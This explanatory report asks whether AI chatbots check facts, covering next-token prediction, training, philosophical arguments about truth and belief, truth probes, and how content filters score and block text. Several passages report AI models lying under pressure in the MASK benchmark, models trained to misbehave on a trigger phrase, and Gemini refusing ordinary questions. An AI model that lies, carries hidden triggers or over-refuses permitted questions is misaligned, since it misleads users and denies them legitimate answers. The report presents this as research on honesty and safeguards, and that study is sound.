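# Do AI chatbots check facts? Verification, truthfulness and content filters in large language models

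## How a chatbot answers, and what checking a fact involves

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about history, medicine, law and the news, and the replies are usually fluent and confident, whether or not they are right. Users and researchers disagree about whether anything inside the program checks a reply before the reader sees it.

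A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training on large amounts of text sets their values. The developer then adds instructions, search tools, filters and an interface. This report uses "system" for the whole product and "language model" for the network alone, a distinction that Shanahan (2022) asks writers on the subject to keep in *Talking About Large Language Models*.

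### One question, step by step

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces how a chatbot answers the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?"

The software first puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see, in front of the question. In the textbook's example, the instructions are to be helpful and knowledgeable and to answer "concisely and correctly". Real system prompts are much longer (the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens). An instruction to answer correctly may change the style of the reply, but it is only more text for the model to continue and gives the model no new way to find out what is correct.

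Next the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The instructions and the question together make 29 tokens. Each token has an index number, which the system replaces with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 values that represents the token's meaning. The network processes these lists layer by layer and outputs a probability for every possible next token. After the words "so long and thanks for", the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After the question about Darwin's book, "Charles" should get a high probability.

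The system then picks one token, which may be the most probable or a slightly less probable one, depending on a setting called temperature. It adds the token to the text and runs the whole text through the network again. Once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes very likely. The loop repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The answer "Charles Darwin" comes out right because the training text contains many pages about Darwin and many questions followed directly by their answers. No program in this loop compares the name with a library catalogue, and the basic loop has no step that takes back a token once the system has picked it.

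The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes newer "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before the final answer, with the clearest gains in mathematics, coding and science. The model produces these steps in the same loop, token by token. It can generate a draft answer, then an objection to it, then a different answer, but these steps do not by themselves bring in any evidence that the model lacked at the start.

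### What training changes

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the network to make that token more likely next time. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the last word missing. A model can learn a fact by completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf", and it can learn a habit of writers from "The professor said that" if the next word is "he" often enough. It learns both through the same procedure because training rewards matching the text.

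A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, first on example instructions with good responses and then on preferences. People (or other models) choose the better of two replies, and the training program makes replies like the chosen one more likely.

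The reply rated better may still be false. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair of replies to the question of whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruits. The rejected reply is "Yes". The chosen reply admits doubt, then falsely claims that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the US. Shanahan argues that a model trained this way still predicts likely text, but the likely text is now the kind raters would approve of. He grants that their approval can improve factual accuracy, but Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* warns that raters may reward responses without promoting truthfulness.

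In a further stage of training, the developer sets problems that a program can mark, such as school arithmetic, and rewards the model when its answer is correct. This is checking in the full sense, but it happens during training, and the finished model does not include the marking program. Some of these exercises do not test whether the answer is true. In one, the model must say whether the government made up the moon landing as propaganda, and it earns the reward if its reply contains any one of "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe".

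### Where instructions, search and filters attach

Instructions are text at the front of the prompt, as described above, while a search happens partway through the loop. The model generates a command, such as a search for "Apple Remote", a separate program runs the search, and the system adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Search is one of the few ways information newer than the training data can reach the answer. Another is for the user to paste in a document.

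Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They remove toxic pages from the training text and train the model on examples of declining illegal requests. They may also run a content filter, which is a rule or classifier that blocks, flags or replaces text in listed categories such as violence or self-harm. These categories do not ordinarily include false statements.

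### What a human fact-checker does

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study of ten fact-checking professionals from five continents, distinguishes two kinds of fact-checking. In internal checking, a publisher's staff review a colleague's work before it appears. In external checking, an independent organisation examines claims that politicians, the press or social media users have already made. A chatbot could in principle do either, by checking its own draft (internal) or by ruling on a rumour that a user has pasted in (external).

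Fact-checkers start by isolating a claim. *Our Process* (FactCheck.org, 2025) describes how staff review transcripts and videos for statements based on facts. "Unemployment rose last month" can be true or false, whereas "the economy is in a sorry state" is hard to check.

Fact-checkers then look for evidence that does not depend on the claim itself. FactCheck.org puts the burden of proof on the speaker and asks for support first. If the speaker provides none, or it doesn't hold up, the staff check primary sources, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment and the House Clerk for votes. The professionals Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred court documents, official statements and raw data to news reports. A Polish fact-checker said that his team does not cite "media citing source". Articles that copy another article add no new evidence. Magazine checkers telephone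 the writer's sources and ask for recordings and transcripts, according to Nieman Storyboard's *how to work with fact checkers* (2025).

The checkers then compare the claim with the evidence, and the pieces of evidence with each other, asking whether a dataset covers the right period and whether its method is sound. Sometimes the evidence is not public, so they ask officials or academics who might have it.

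The verdict may be a label ("true", "half-true", "false") or a sentence identifying which part of the claim is wrong. Some interviewees found it hard to explain how they reach a verdict and spoke of instinct built up over years, but when pressed they pointed to the evidence. Several said colleagues review their decisions, and in one organisation the whole team has to agree before an article is published.

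Last, if a claim fails the check, somebody rewrites it or takes it out. Magazines check facts in the week or two between editing and production, while the text can still change. FactCheck.org has a checker go through its own articles word by word, and it corrects a published article when new information materially alters the story.

Checking a fact mainly involves comparing a claim with evidence from somewhere other than the claim itself, in a way that can change what the reader gets. A writer who rereads a draft, finds it convincing and sends it off has not checked it, even if everything in it is true.

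### Three questions to put to any system

The same features yield three questions for a chatbot.

1. Accuracy: are its statements true more often than chance or habit would explain?
2. Self-check: does it evaluate a claim in a way that can disagree with its first answer, and change it?
3. Source check: does it compare the claim with evidence from outside the model?

A fact-checking score is meaningful only when compared with the score that chance or a fixed habit would produce. For example, if 80 of the 100 claims in a test are false, a program that labels every claim "false" scores 80 percent without reading any of them.

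A self-check uses only what the model learned in training. It resembles a person blurting out a name, then thinking again and correcting it. However thorough it sounds, a self-check counts as checking a fact only if the second evaluation sometimes rejects the first answer and the system then acts on that rejection. A source check compares the answer with a document or a database. The wording of a reply doesn't show whether this comparison took place, because a model can generate the phrase "according to the health ministry" even if no program has opened the ministry's page.

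High accuracy does not mean that the answer to either of the other questions is yes. Shanahan compares two prompts. A model will continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". It produces the fact about the physical world in the same way as the line of the rhyme, by generating text that is likely to come next. The Armstrong answer is true, but that does not show that anything checked it.

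A printed encyclopedia is accurate because its editors checked the entries, though nobody checks them again when a reader opens it. A language model can similarly owe its accuracy to other people's checking, through the careful books and articles in its training text. This accuracy doesn't extend to facts that the text leaves out or that have changed since it was written. If a minister resigned yesterday, a model whose training ended last year may still name her as the minister. A self-check would draw on the same old text, but a source check could catch the error.

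An answer can also be checked and still be wrong, because a system can run a search, compare its answer with the page it found and repeat a mistake on that page.

### "Barack Obama was born in Chicago"

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example to which all three questions apply. A model receives the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and continues with "Chicago", although the right answer is Honolulu.

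The error does not come from a lack of information about Obama, who worked and taught in Chicago and whose name appears alongside the city's in a great many documents. Cheang and colleagues attribute mistakes of this type to such associations, which are real but which the model uses where they do not apply. The sentence is also fluent, and it contains no violence, insults or dangerous instructions that would trigger an ordinary content filter.

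A self-check would have to produce Honolulu on a second evaluation and rank it above Chicago. That might fail, because the second evaluation uses the same network, with the same strong link between Obama and Chicago. A source check would have to find a reliable record of Obama's birth, not just one of the many pages that mention Obama and Chicago together.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about chatbots and truth comes from using one word for several properties. The example sorts most of them out.

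| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of a system's statements that are true | It names 100 birthplaces and gets 90 right: 90 percent |
| Truthfulness | The tendency to state what is true and avoid stating what is false, including by admitting ignorance | It gives Honolulu for Obama, and for an obscure councillor it admits that it does not know |
| Honesty | Agreement between what a system says and what it internally represents as true | It represents Honolulu as true but writes "Chicago" to please a user: dishonest |
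| Groundedness | Whether the supplied documents support a statement | The user supplies a faulty biography that gives Chicago, and the answer repeats it: grounded and false |
| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right | Of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence, 80 in 100 are right |
| Refusal | Declining because the content is not allowed | It will not explain how to obtain someone's social security number |
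| Abstention | Declining because the answer is not known well enough | "I don't know what malaria is" |

"Chicago" is also a hallucination, the usual word for a false or unsupported statement that a system presents as fact.

Honesty is the hardest of these to measure because it requires finding out what a model "believes". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It then puts the model under pressure, for example with a task that a false statement would help it complete, and counts a lie when the new statement contradicts the belief. It defines accuracy as whether the belief matches the facts, which differs slightly from the share of statements that are true. Under these definitions, a model that answers "Chicago" every time, with or without pressure, is honest even though its answer is wrong.

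Highly capable models of early 2025 tended to hold true beliefs on more than 70 percent of the examples, but none of the leading models plotted was plainly honest under pressure on more than 46 percent. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training, while honesty tended to fall. Those models are old now and the percentages will have changed, but a high score for knowing facts is still not evidence of honesty.

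Many researchers, including Cheang and colleagues, also use "refusal" when a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, not only when a content policy forbids an answer. A paper's refusal rate may therefore measure either kind of declining.

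## The argument over whether a text predictor can check anything

One argument, which needs no experiment, is that a language model cannot check anything because developers train it to predict text. Several philosophers and computer scientists have developed this argument in detail, and others think it is mistaken. Some proponents deny that a model has beliefs and some deny that it cares about truth, but a program could lack both and still catch a wrong birthplace. A self-check would be hopeless only if nothing inside the model differed between true sentences and false ones.

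### No outside reality to measure words against

Shanahan imagines Alice asking Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might then say that both of them knew. Shanahan thinks "knew" means something different in the two cases. Bob can look at the world, open a book, ask somebody who knows or debate the question, and in each case he appeals to a standard outside himself, whereas the model inside BOT has only learned which words tend to follow which.

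The argument runs as follows.

1. A language model only models which words are likely to follow which other words.
2. It has no access to an outside reality against which it could measure those words, and no other outside standard, such as agreement with other speakers.
3. Nothing counts as a belief about the world unless its holder can update it in the light of evidence from that world.
4. So the bare model has no beliefs, and talk of truth fits, at most, a larger system that consults evidence.

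Shanahan calls it a category mistake to conclude that a model knows the answer because it can predict the next word. Predicting that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

Shanahan says explicitly that he is not arguing that no chatbot could ever have beliefs, though people often cite him for that view. He considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its own model to keep its predictions accurate. He concedes that talk of belief becomes "more compelling" for such a system as a whole, although it would still be very unlike a person who learned language by living among other speakers. He is slightly more generous to an imagined program that generates hypotheses about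 a picture, checks them against the picture (perhaps by asking a person) and then trains its language model to stop producing the ones that turned out false.

Both concessions describe a source check followed by a correction. Shanahan last revised the paper in February 2023 and could already cite research systems that consulted outside sources. Search has since become an ordinary part of the product. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT's search tools are on by default. The second premise therefore still describes the network but not what most people use. The third premise is harder to apply, because whether a search updates a belief depends on how long an update has to last. A search can change one answer, but it leaves the network unchanged, so the next user's question starts from the same stored associations.

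Shanahan also makes a stronger claim. He accepts that training may produce complicated mechanisms inside the network, but argues that they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words the model predicts. He is right if "sensitive" means that the mechanisms would change when the world does, because the network stays fixed after training. But "sensitive" could also mean that the network's internal state differs between true and false sentences, whatever the reason. Researchers can test this by giving the network both kinds of sentence and comparing its internal states.

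Some results count against him on this second meaning. Anthropic had models classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies its researchers had trained into them. The average AUROC was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Because the test concerned lies, the result is more direct evidence about honesty than about whether a model can recognise an error when it has no better answer.

Shanahan is more open to the possibility that a model can reason. Logic works the same way whatever the sentences are about, so a lack of contact with the world does not rule out reasoning. He allows that somebody might find a mechanism inside a model that follows the rules of logic, in which case people could trust its arguments. It isn't obvious why truth should be different. People wrote that Burundi is south of Rwanda because it is, so a network could learn something about the world at second hand from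 its training text.

Second-hand contact is risky because the network may pick up something that merely accompanies the truth. Shanahan gives the example of a program that describes pictures. It may report a dog because the picture contains a kennel, and it will then report a dog when the kennel is empty. The "Chicago" answer in the Obama example is the same sort of mistake.

In *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024), the linguists Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari use the grammar of assertion to reach a conclusion similar to Shanahan's. On their account, a speaker who asserts something has first judged it to be true, based on evidence about reality and on private beliefs and preferences. Speakers use words such as "must" and "obviously" to tell listeners about that judgement. A model has no such evidence, beliefs or preferences, they argue, so it can imitate the wording of a judgement ("John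 must be at home") without making one.

This argument is a fair warning that a chatbot's "probably" and "clearly" may reflect the habits of human writers rather than any weighing of evidence. It is weaker as a proof that models cannot judge. One premise, that a model has no beliefs of its own, is the point in dispute. The other, that a model has no evidence relating to reality, needs qualifying once a system has opened a health ministry's web page, because the page is evidence of some kind even if the system uses it badly.

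### Indifference to truth

The most quoted version of the argument, which concerns motive, is "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A post of the same title on the linguistics blog Language Log reprints the passage in which Frankfurt separates the bullshitter from the liar. Both pretend to be telling the truth, but the liar hides that he wants us to believe something he supposes to be false, while the bullshitter hides that he has little interest in whether what he says is true. The bullshitter may even be right, like a student who guesses well in a seminar without having done the reading.

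Hicks and colleagues divide the concept in two. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk about the debate, gives their definitions:

- Soft bullshit is an utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth but does not intend to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- Hard bullshit adds that intention.

They argue for the soft version by considering whether ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, those intentions come from what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce humanlike text, a different aim from accuracy. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. They are more cautious about the hard version because it requires the program to have intentions. They think one could ascribe such intentions to it, since its function is to pass for a normal conversation partner.

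On this view, every answer is bullshit, including the correct ones. The three philosophers accept that true sentences may be more likely continuations than false ones, which would make a chatbot more accurate than chance, but they reply that good human bullshit also contains some truth. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the program usually perceives the world correctly, even though the same process produces both right and wrong answers.

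The weak point is the word "indifferent", which in the first case means only that the program has no intention to tell the truth. A kitchen thermometer has no such intention either, but cooks rely on it because its reading changes with the temperature of the meat. Hicks and colleagues respond to a similar objection about rocks by saying that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. This explains why the text can mislead people, but it doesn't show that what the text says is independent of the facts.

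In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article in Times Higher Education, Routledge (2025) argues this point using research he had published in the same journal as the original paper. He argues that Frankfurt's purpose was moral. The bullshitter threatens respect for truth because he has some other motive, and without that motive the concept does not apply. An actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody would call this bullshitting. Routledge adds that chatbots have biases but no motive that threatens truth.

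He also denies that models are indifferent to truth in practice. A compass needle follows the Earth's magnetic field and so helps a walker find geographic north, although nothing in it represents north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. He says that how well this indirect tracking works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning.

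A reader of the article objected that the magnetic and geographic poles are different places, and that a compass becomes more erratic the closer one gets to the geographic pole. This makes the comparison more useful, because a compass is accurate enough in most places and badly wrong in some, and the needle looks the same in both. Text prediction, which like a compass has no check on its own output, should also do well where what people write agrees with the facts, and badly where a false association is common or hardly anyone has written on the subject.

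Gunkel and Coghlan, whose 2025 response Wyatt summarises, would define bullshit by the quality of the text rather than the speaker's attitude. They give three reasons. Models fine-tuned for correctness do appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Comparing a model with a human bullshitter also implies that the model could have cared about truth, which is contentious. Finally, a useful definition should apply to some of a model's answers but not all.

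Wyatt illustrates the third reason with two requests. He asks ChatGPT to list five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of the articles it lists exists. He asks Claude to review one of his drafts, and the review identifies real flaws he had missed. On the account by Hicks and colleagues, both replies are bullshit. Wyatt finds this hard to accept. However, he does not think the three reasons are decisive, because a more sophisticated account of the speaker's attitude could avoid the first and third problems.

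Even if bullshit is defined by the quality of a statement, the statement can still be accurate. Cova (2024) discusses a menu that lists sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name is bullshit, but a practised diner could work out from it what the dish contains. Wyatt proposes that an assertion is bullshit if somebody offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. On this definition, a system is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces such assertions more often than not. Researchers could in principle count how often a given system produces them for a given type of question.

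Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, also argues that the answer depends on the system. She says that models need not bullshit if they have appropriate guardrails, and that their tendency to do so varies with the make-up of the model, as it does with human speakers.

Each side addresses part of the question of whether a system checks facts. Hicks and colleagues ask how the text was produced, but their answer relies on the program's motives, which are hard to establish and not really needed. The critics ask about results, which can be measured, but one can't tell from a count of good answers whether a check produced them. A numerical "Bullshit Index" is meant to measure indifference to truth by comparing what a model asserts with what it internally represents.

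### From the training objective to the mechanism

Most of these arguments rest on an inference from how a model was trained to what it contains. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, find this inference both in Shanahan and in an influential 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that stitch together word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. The inference needs two premises: that training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, and that a network rewarded only for prediction will contain nothing that represents whether a sentence is true.

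Levinstein and Herrmann reject the second premise. A training objective determines which networks score well, but not how they must work to do so. Beliefs about the world might help in predicting text, they argue, and the best theories of belief and decision-making make this "a very live possibility". In many settings, a system can be expected to track the truth in order to reach some other goal. Natural selection, for example, favors survival and reproduction rather than true belief as such, yet it has produced animals that accurately remember where they buried their food.

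Arithmetic shows how the same thing could happen with text. Suppose the training text contains thousands of sums with their answers. A network that memorised them would fail on any sum it had not seen, while one that had learned to add would predict those answers correctly too. Training would therefore favour the network that had learned to add, even though the objective is only to predict the next token.

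But the same pressure can also favour tracking what a given sort of writer would write. A network has to predict posts by people who believe that the Earth is flat, and the Earth's true shape is a poor guide to their next word. A good predictor might represent both what is true and what the writer would say, or it might get by with a rough mixture that mostly substitutes "widely repeated" for "true". The argument from usefulness therefore shows that a model could have a truth-tracking mechanism, but not that any particular model has one. Levinstein and Herrmann draw the same conclusion and say that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

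The first premise is also out of date, because developers now reward models for replies that people approve of and for correct answers, as well as for likely text. Experiments are also needed to find out how far these rewards favour true statements outside mathematics and programming.

Levinstein and Herrmann are just as critical of people who claim to have found a model's beliefs. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations as it processes statements labelled true or false. On Meta's LLaMA 30b, probes trained on other subjects correctly sorted 81 to 83 percent of statements about science. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. New probes trained on the original science statements and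 some negated statements about companies reached only 53 to 60 percent on the negated science statements.

LLaMA 30b is now an old model, but their explanation does not depend on its age. A probe learns to predict the labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. Among such statements, many other properties coincide with truth almost perfectly. The probe may have learned to detect "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". This is the kennel problem again, and it is particularly serious for fact-checking, because a fact-checker is most useful where common beliefs are false.

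A method by Burns and colleagues does without the labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and to avoid the easy solution of giving both 0.5. The hope is that only truth behaves in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann show that many other properties do too. For any statement x and any property P:

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

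A probe that tracks whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed meets the requirement as well as one that tracks truth alone. In tests, these probes scored between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. Most had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

### What would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if a better probe separated true statements from false ones, including negations, that would not be enough to call its output the model's belief. They compare the probe to a person who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them or use them when he buys shares.

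They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. The internal pattern must carry information about whether the statement is true. The model must use the pattern to do its task. And the pattern must be able to be wrong, because a state that could never misrepresent anything would not represent anything.

The condition about use matters most for a self-check. In the Obama example, a researcher might find a pattern inside the model that marks "Chicago" as wrong. If that pattern does not affect which token the system picks, the reader still gets "Chicago". Such a pattern would be a good reason to build a checker, but the system would not yet have one.

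*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises another difficulty with saying that language models have beliefs. Philosophers usually require beliefs to be coherent, so a person who believes a statement does not also believe its negation. It is unclear why a language model should meet this requirement when its training text comes from millions of writers who contradict each other.

The other difficulty is about strength of belief. A person can be 90 percent sure that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*. A model also outputs probabilities, but they are probabilities of tokens. A model asked who wrote the book might give 60 percent to "Charles" and the rest to "Darwin" and "The", all of which can begin a correct answer. This split reflects uncertainty only about wording, so the 60 percent doesn't measure the model's confidence that Darwin wrote the book.

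Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) complain that researchers were already measuring belief in models without a shared theory of what they were measuring. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they respond by proposing conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like.

The problem persists in later models. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. They think it is still hard to tell whether such a model is deceiving strategically or running something closer to a conditioned reflex. The post *Did you lie?* tested several lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie for the study, and concluded that existing detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying. Models may still have internal signals of truth, but a single high accuracy score on one set of simple statements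 is weak evidence that anyone has found one.

### The dispute in public

Public statements about chatbots often move from the training objective to a conclusion about truth in a sentence or two. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), a comment by the British fact-checking charity, followed an episode in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a series of antisemitic posts. Full Fact explains that large language models learn to predict the next word and that they "have no awareness of truth or harm". It adds that they will struggle to tell a scientifically accurate article from a baseless conspiracy theory. (Researchers who audited chatbots for the journal BMJ Open make a related statement, that chatbots do not weigh evidence.)

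Anyone can test whether a model can tell an accurate article from a conspiracy theory by collecting articles of both kinds and counting how many it sorts correctly. No test score is likely to settle whether the model has "awareness" of truth, which is a question for the philosophers above. But a model might sort the articles well without any awareness, so a lack of awareness is not evidence that it can't tell them apart.

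Full Fact also writes that it uses language models to help its own fact-checkers review material faster, more widely and more accurately. This is consistent with its warning, because people still look for the evidence and reach the verdict. Shanahan similarly attributes anything that deserves to be called checking to the whole system, not to the model alone.

On its help page about this question, OpenAI says ChatGPT can be helpful but is not always right. It says the responses are based on patterns in the training data and warns that the model may sound very confident when it is wrong. It also lists tools that can improve accuracy, chiefly web search and deep research, a mode that draws on many sources.

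Users can see whether search is on from the icons in the input bar, or from web sources cited in the reply, but neither guarantees that each sentence agrees with the page cited beside it. OpenAI tells users to visit the links themselves when accuracy matters. It also recommends treating ChatGPT's text as a first draft and verifying quotations, data and references.

According to the same page, ChatGPT may make up an answer if asked whether it wrote a particular essay. Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation would cover this. A model asked about its own beliefs probably gives a reasonable reply of the kind that training favoured, without inspecting its internal state. So asking a chatbot "Did you check that?" is a poor way to find out whether it did. A record of its searches and the pages they returned is much better evidence.

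### Which premises evidence can test

Part of the disagreement is about the word "check". If checking requires a belief, a concern for truth or a judgement like a person's, philosophical arguments decide the matter and experiments hardly bear on it. Ordinary usage is less demanding. A spelling checker compares each word with a dictionary and flags the ones that are missing, and it doesn't need to care about spelling to do so. Checking a fact is much harder, but in the sense used here it also consists of a comparison that can change the result. Researchers can test whether a chatbot makes such a comparison.

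| Premise | Who relies on it | What evidence can test | What turns on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no access to outside reality | Shanahan | Whether the system ran a search and what it retrieved | Whether reading a web page counts as access to reality |
| Mechanisms inside the model cannot be sensitive to truth | Shanahan | Whether internal states differ between true and false statements, on new subjects and with negations | Whether "sensitive" requires a response to events after training |
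| A belief must change in the light of evidence | Shanahan | Whether the system corrects its answer when it meets good contrary evidence | Whether a correction that lasts for one conversation is enough |
| An assertion requires a judgement that it is true | Giannakidou and Mari | Whether words such as "probably" match how often the answer is right | What a judgement is, and whether a check needs one |
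| A program with no intention to tell the truth is indifferent to it | Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Whether its answers vary with the facts | Whether "indifferent" describes a motive or a pattern of results |
| Training for prediction cannot produce a mechanism that tracks truth | Bender and colleagues, as Levinstein and Herrmann read them | Whether any trained model contains such a mechanism and uses it | Little, once "tracks" has a definition |
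| A signal that separates true from false statements is the model's belief | Some builders of probes | Whether the signal survives new kinds of statement and affects the answer | Whether information, use and the possibility of error add up to belief |

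## How a content filter decides what to block

A content filter checks text against a policy, which lists the kinds of text the developer does not want the system to accept or show, such as threats or instructions for self-harm. The result can change what the reader gets. Whether a filter also checks facts depends on what the policy lists and what information the filter receives.

### Kinds of filter

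The simplest filter is a word list. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells filters called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to companies that build chatbots. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a word filter that blocks exact matches with words or phrases the company has listed, such as profanity or a competitor's name. The program compares strings of letters, regardless of what the sentence means. A company can also describe a whole topic to avoid, as a bank might do with illegal investment advice.

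Other filters are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories. A classifier can check the user's message before the language model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it. Llama Guard 4, which anyone can download from Meta, does both. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, filtering the message stops an unsafe request early, while filtering the reply gives the language model a chance to answer a dangerous question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering messages reduced violations more than filtering replies did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate. For chatbots that use tools, Microsoft also allows a classifier to check the command the chatbot sends to a tool and what the tool returns.

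Developers also put rules in the system prompt, such as an instruction not to give legal advice. No separate program enforces these rules, and the language model usually but not always follows them. After the Grok episode, Full Fact criticised xAI for changing the chatbot's prompts rather than its training data, which it expected to alter the chatbot's style but not to change it fundamentally. Full Fact also said that prompts are very hard to test because no engineer can consider every combination of inputs.

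Refusals can also come from the model's training on examples of declined requests, with no separate component, category score or threshold involved.

These mechanisms look much the same from the outside. In 2024 the technology site Gizmodo put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots. Google's Gemini declined ten of them, including "Where is Gaza", which the other four answered in detail. Gemini could have been trained to refuse the question, or a classifier could have stopped it before it reached the model. The chatbots have changed since, but *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, points out that developers still disclose little about how their safeguards work.

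A study that Lipphardt and colleagues presented in 2026 covers more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive queries in 13 languages. It separates "hard" moderation, a complete refusal, from "soft" moderation, which includes evasive, partial or false answers. Moderated replies were on average about half as long as the others, and they arrived sooner. The researchers take this as a sign that filtering happens early, although a short refusal also takes less time to generate. They measured factual correctness separately with an automated judge, and error rates ranged from under 2 percent for Gemini models to nearly 7 percent for DeepSeek.

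### From a written policy to a blocked reply

A classifier starts with a written policy. For example, OpenAI offers developers a free classifier called the moderation endpoint, and OpenAI's *Moderation* defines the endpoint's violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury".

Next, people label examples according to the policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of real data with identifying details removed, labels from expert annotators, and artificial examples. Some of the artificial examples were meant to stop the classifier from treating any mention of certain groups as hateful. OpenAI took a template such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a demographic group or a random object, such as "black blanket". The sentence about the group counts as hateful, while the one about the blanket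 counts as safe even though it isn't true.

Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. The classifier can then give a new text a score from 0 to 1 in each category, where a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in that category. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero in every other category.

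The developer chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any reply that scores above it. Suppose a reply describing a boxing match scores 0.62 for violence. A homework service for children with a threshold of 0.5 would block it, while a tool for crime novelists with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. Neither decision depends on whether the reply describes the match accurately.

Some vendors use levels instead of numbers, and the levels do not all measure the same thing. AWS's levels express confidence. According to its *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, one statement can be rated high for hate, low for insults and medium for violence. Microsoft's levels express severity, from "safe" through "low" and "medium" to "high". By default, Microsoft blocks text from medium severity upwards and images from low. Its settings are easy to misread because a table in the documentation labels the "low"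 threshold the least restrictive but describes it as flagging everything from low severity up, which makes it the most restrictive.

Llama Guard is itself a language model. Its reply begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the categories violated. With the previous version, developers could get a score from the probability of the first token, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

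The last step is to act on the filter's result. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, so a developer might send borderline text to a human reviewer. It also warns that a refusal can itself be flagged if it discusses harmful content. On Microsoft's Azure service, a blocked prompt produces an error message, and a blocked reply normally comes back empty. If the system shows replies as it generates them, the text stops partway. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter is down or too slow, the reply goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the developer's software can read.

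### Two published category lists

OpenAI's moderation endpoint has 13 categories, in six families.

| Family | Categories | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment; harassment/threatening | Harassing language towards any target; the same with violence or serious harm |
| Hate | hate; hate/threatening | Hate based on race, religion, disability and similar characteristics; the same with violence or serious harm |
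| Illicit | illicit; illicit/violent | Advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting; the same with references to violence or getting a weapon |
| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Depicting or promoting self-harm; a speaker's own intention; encouragement or instructions |
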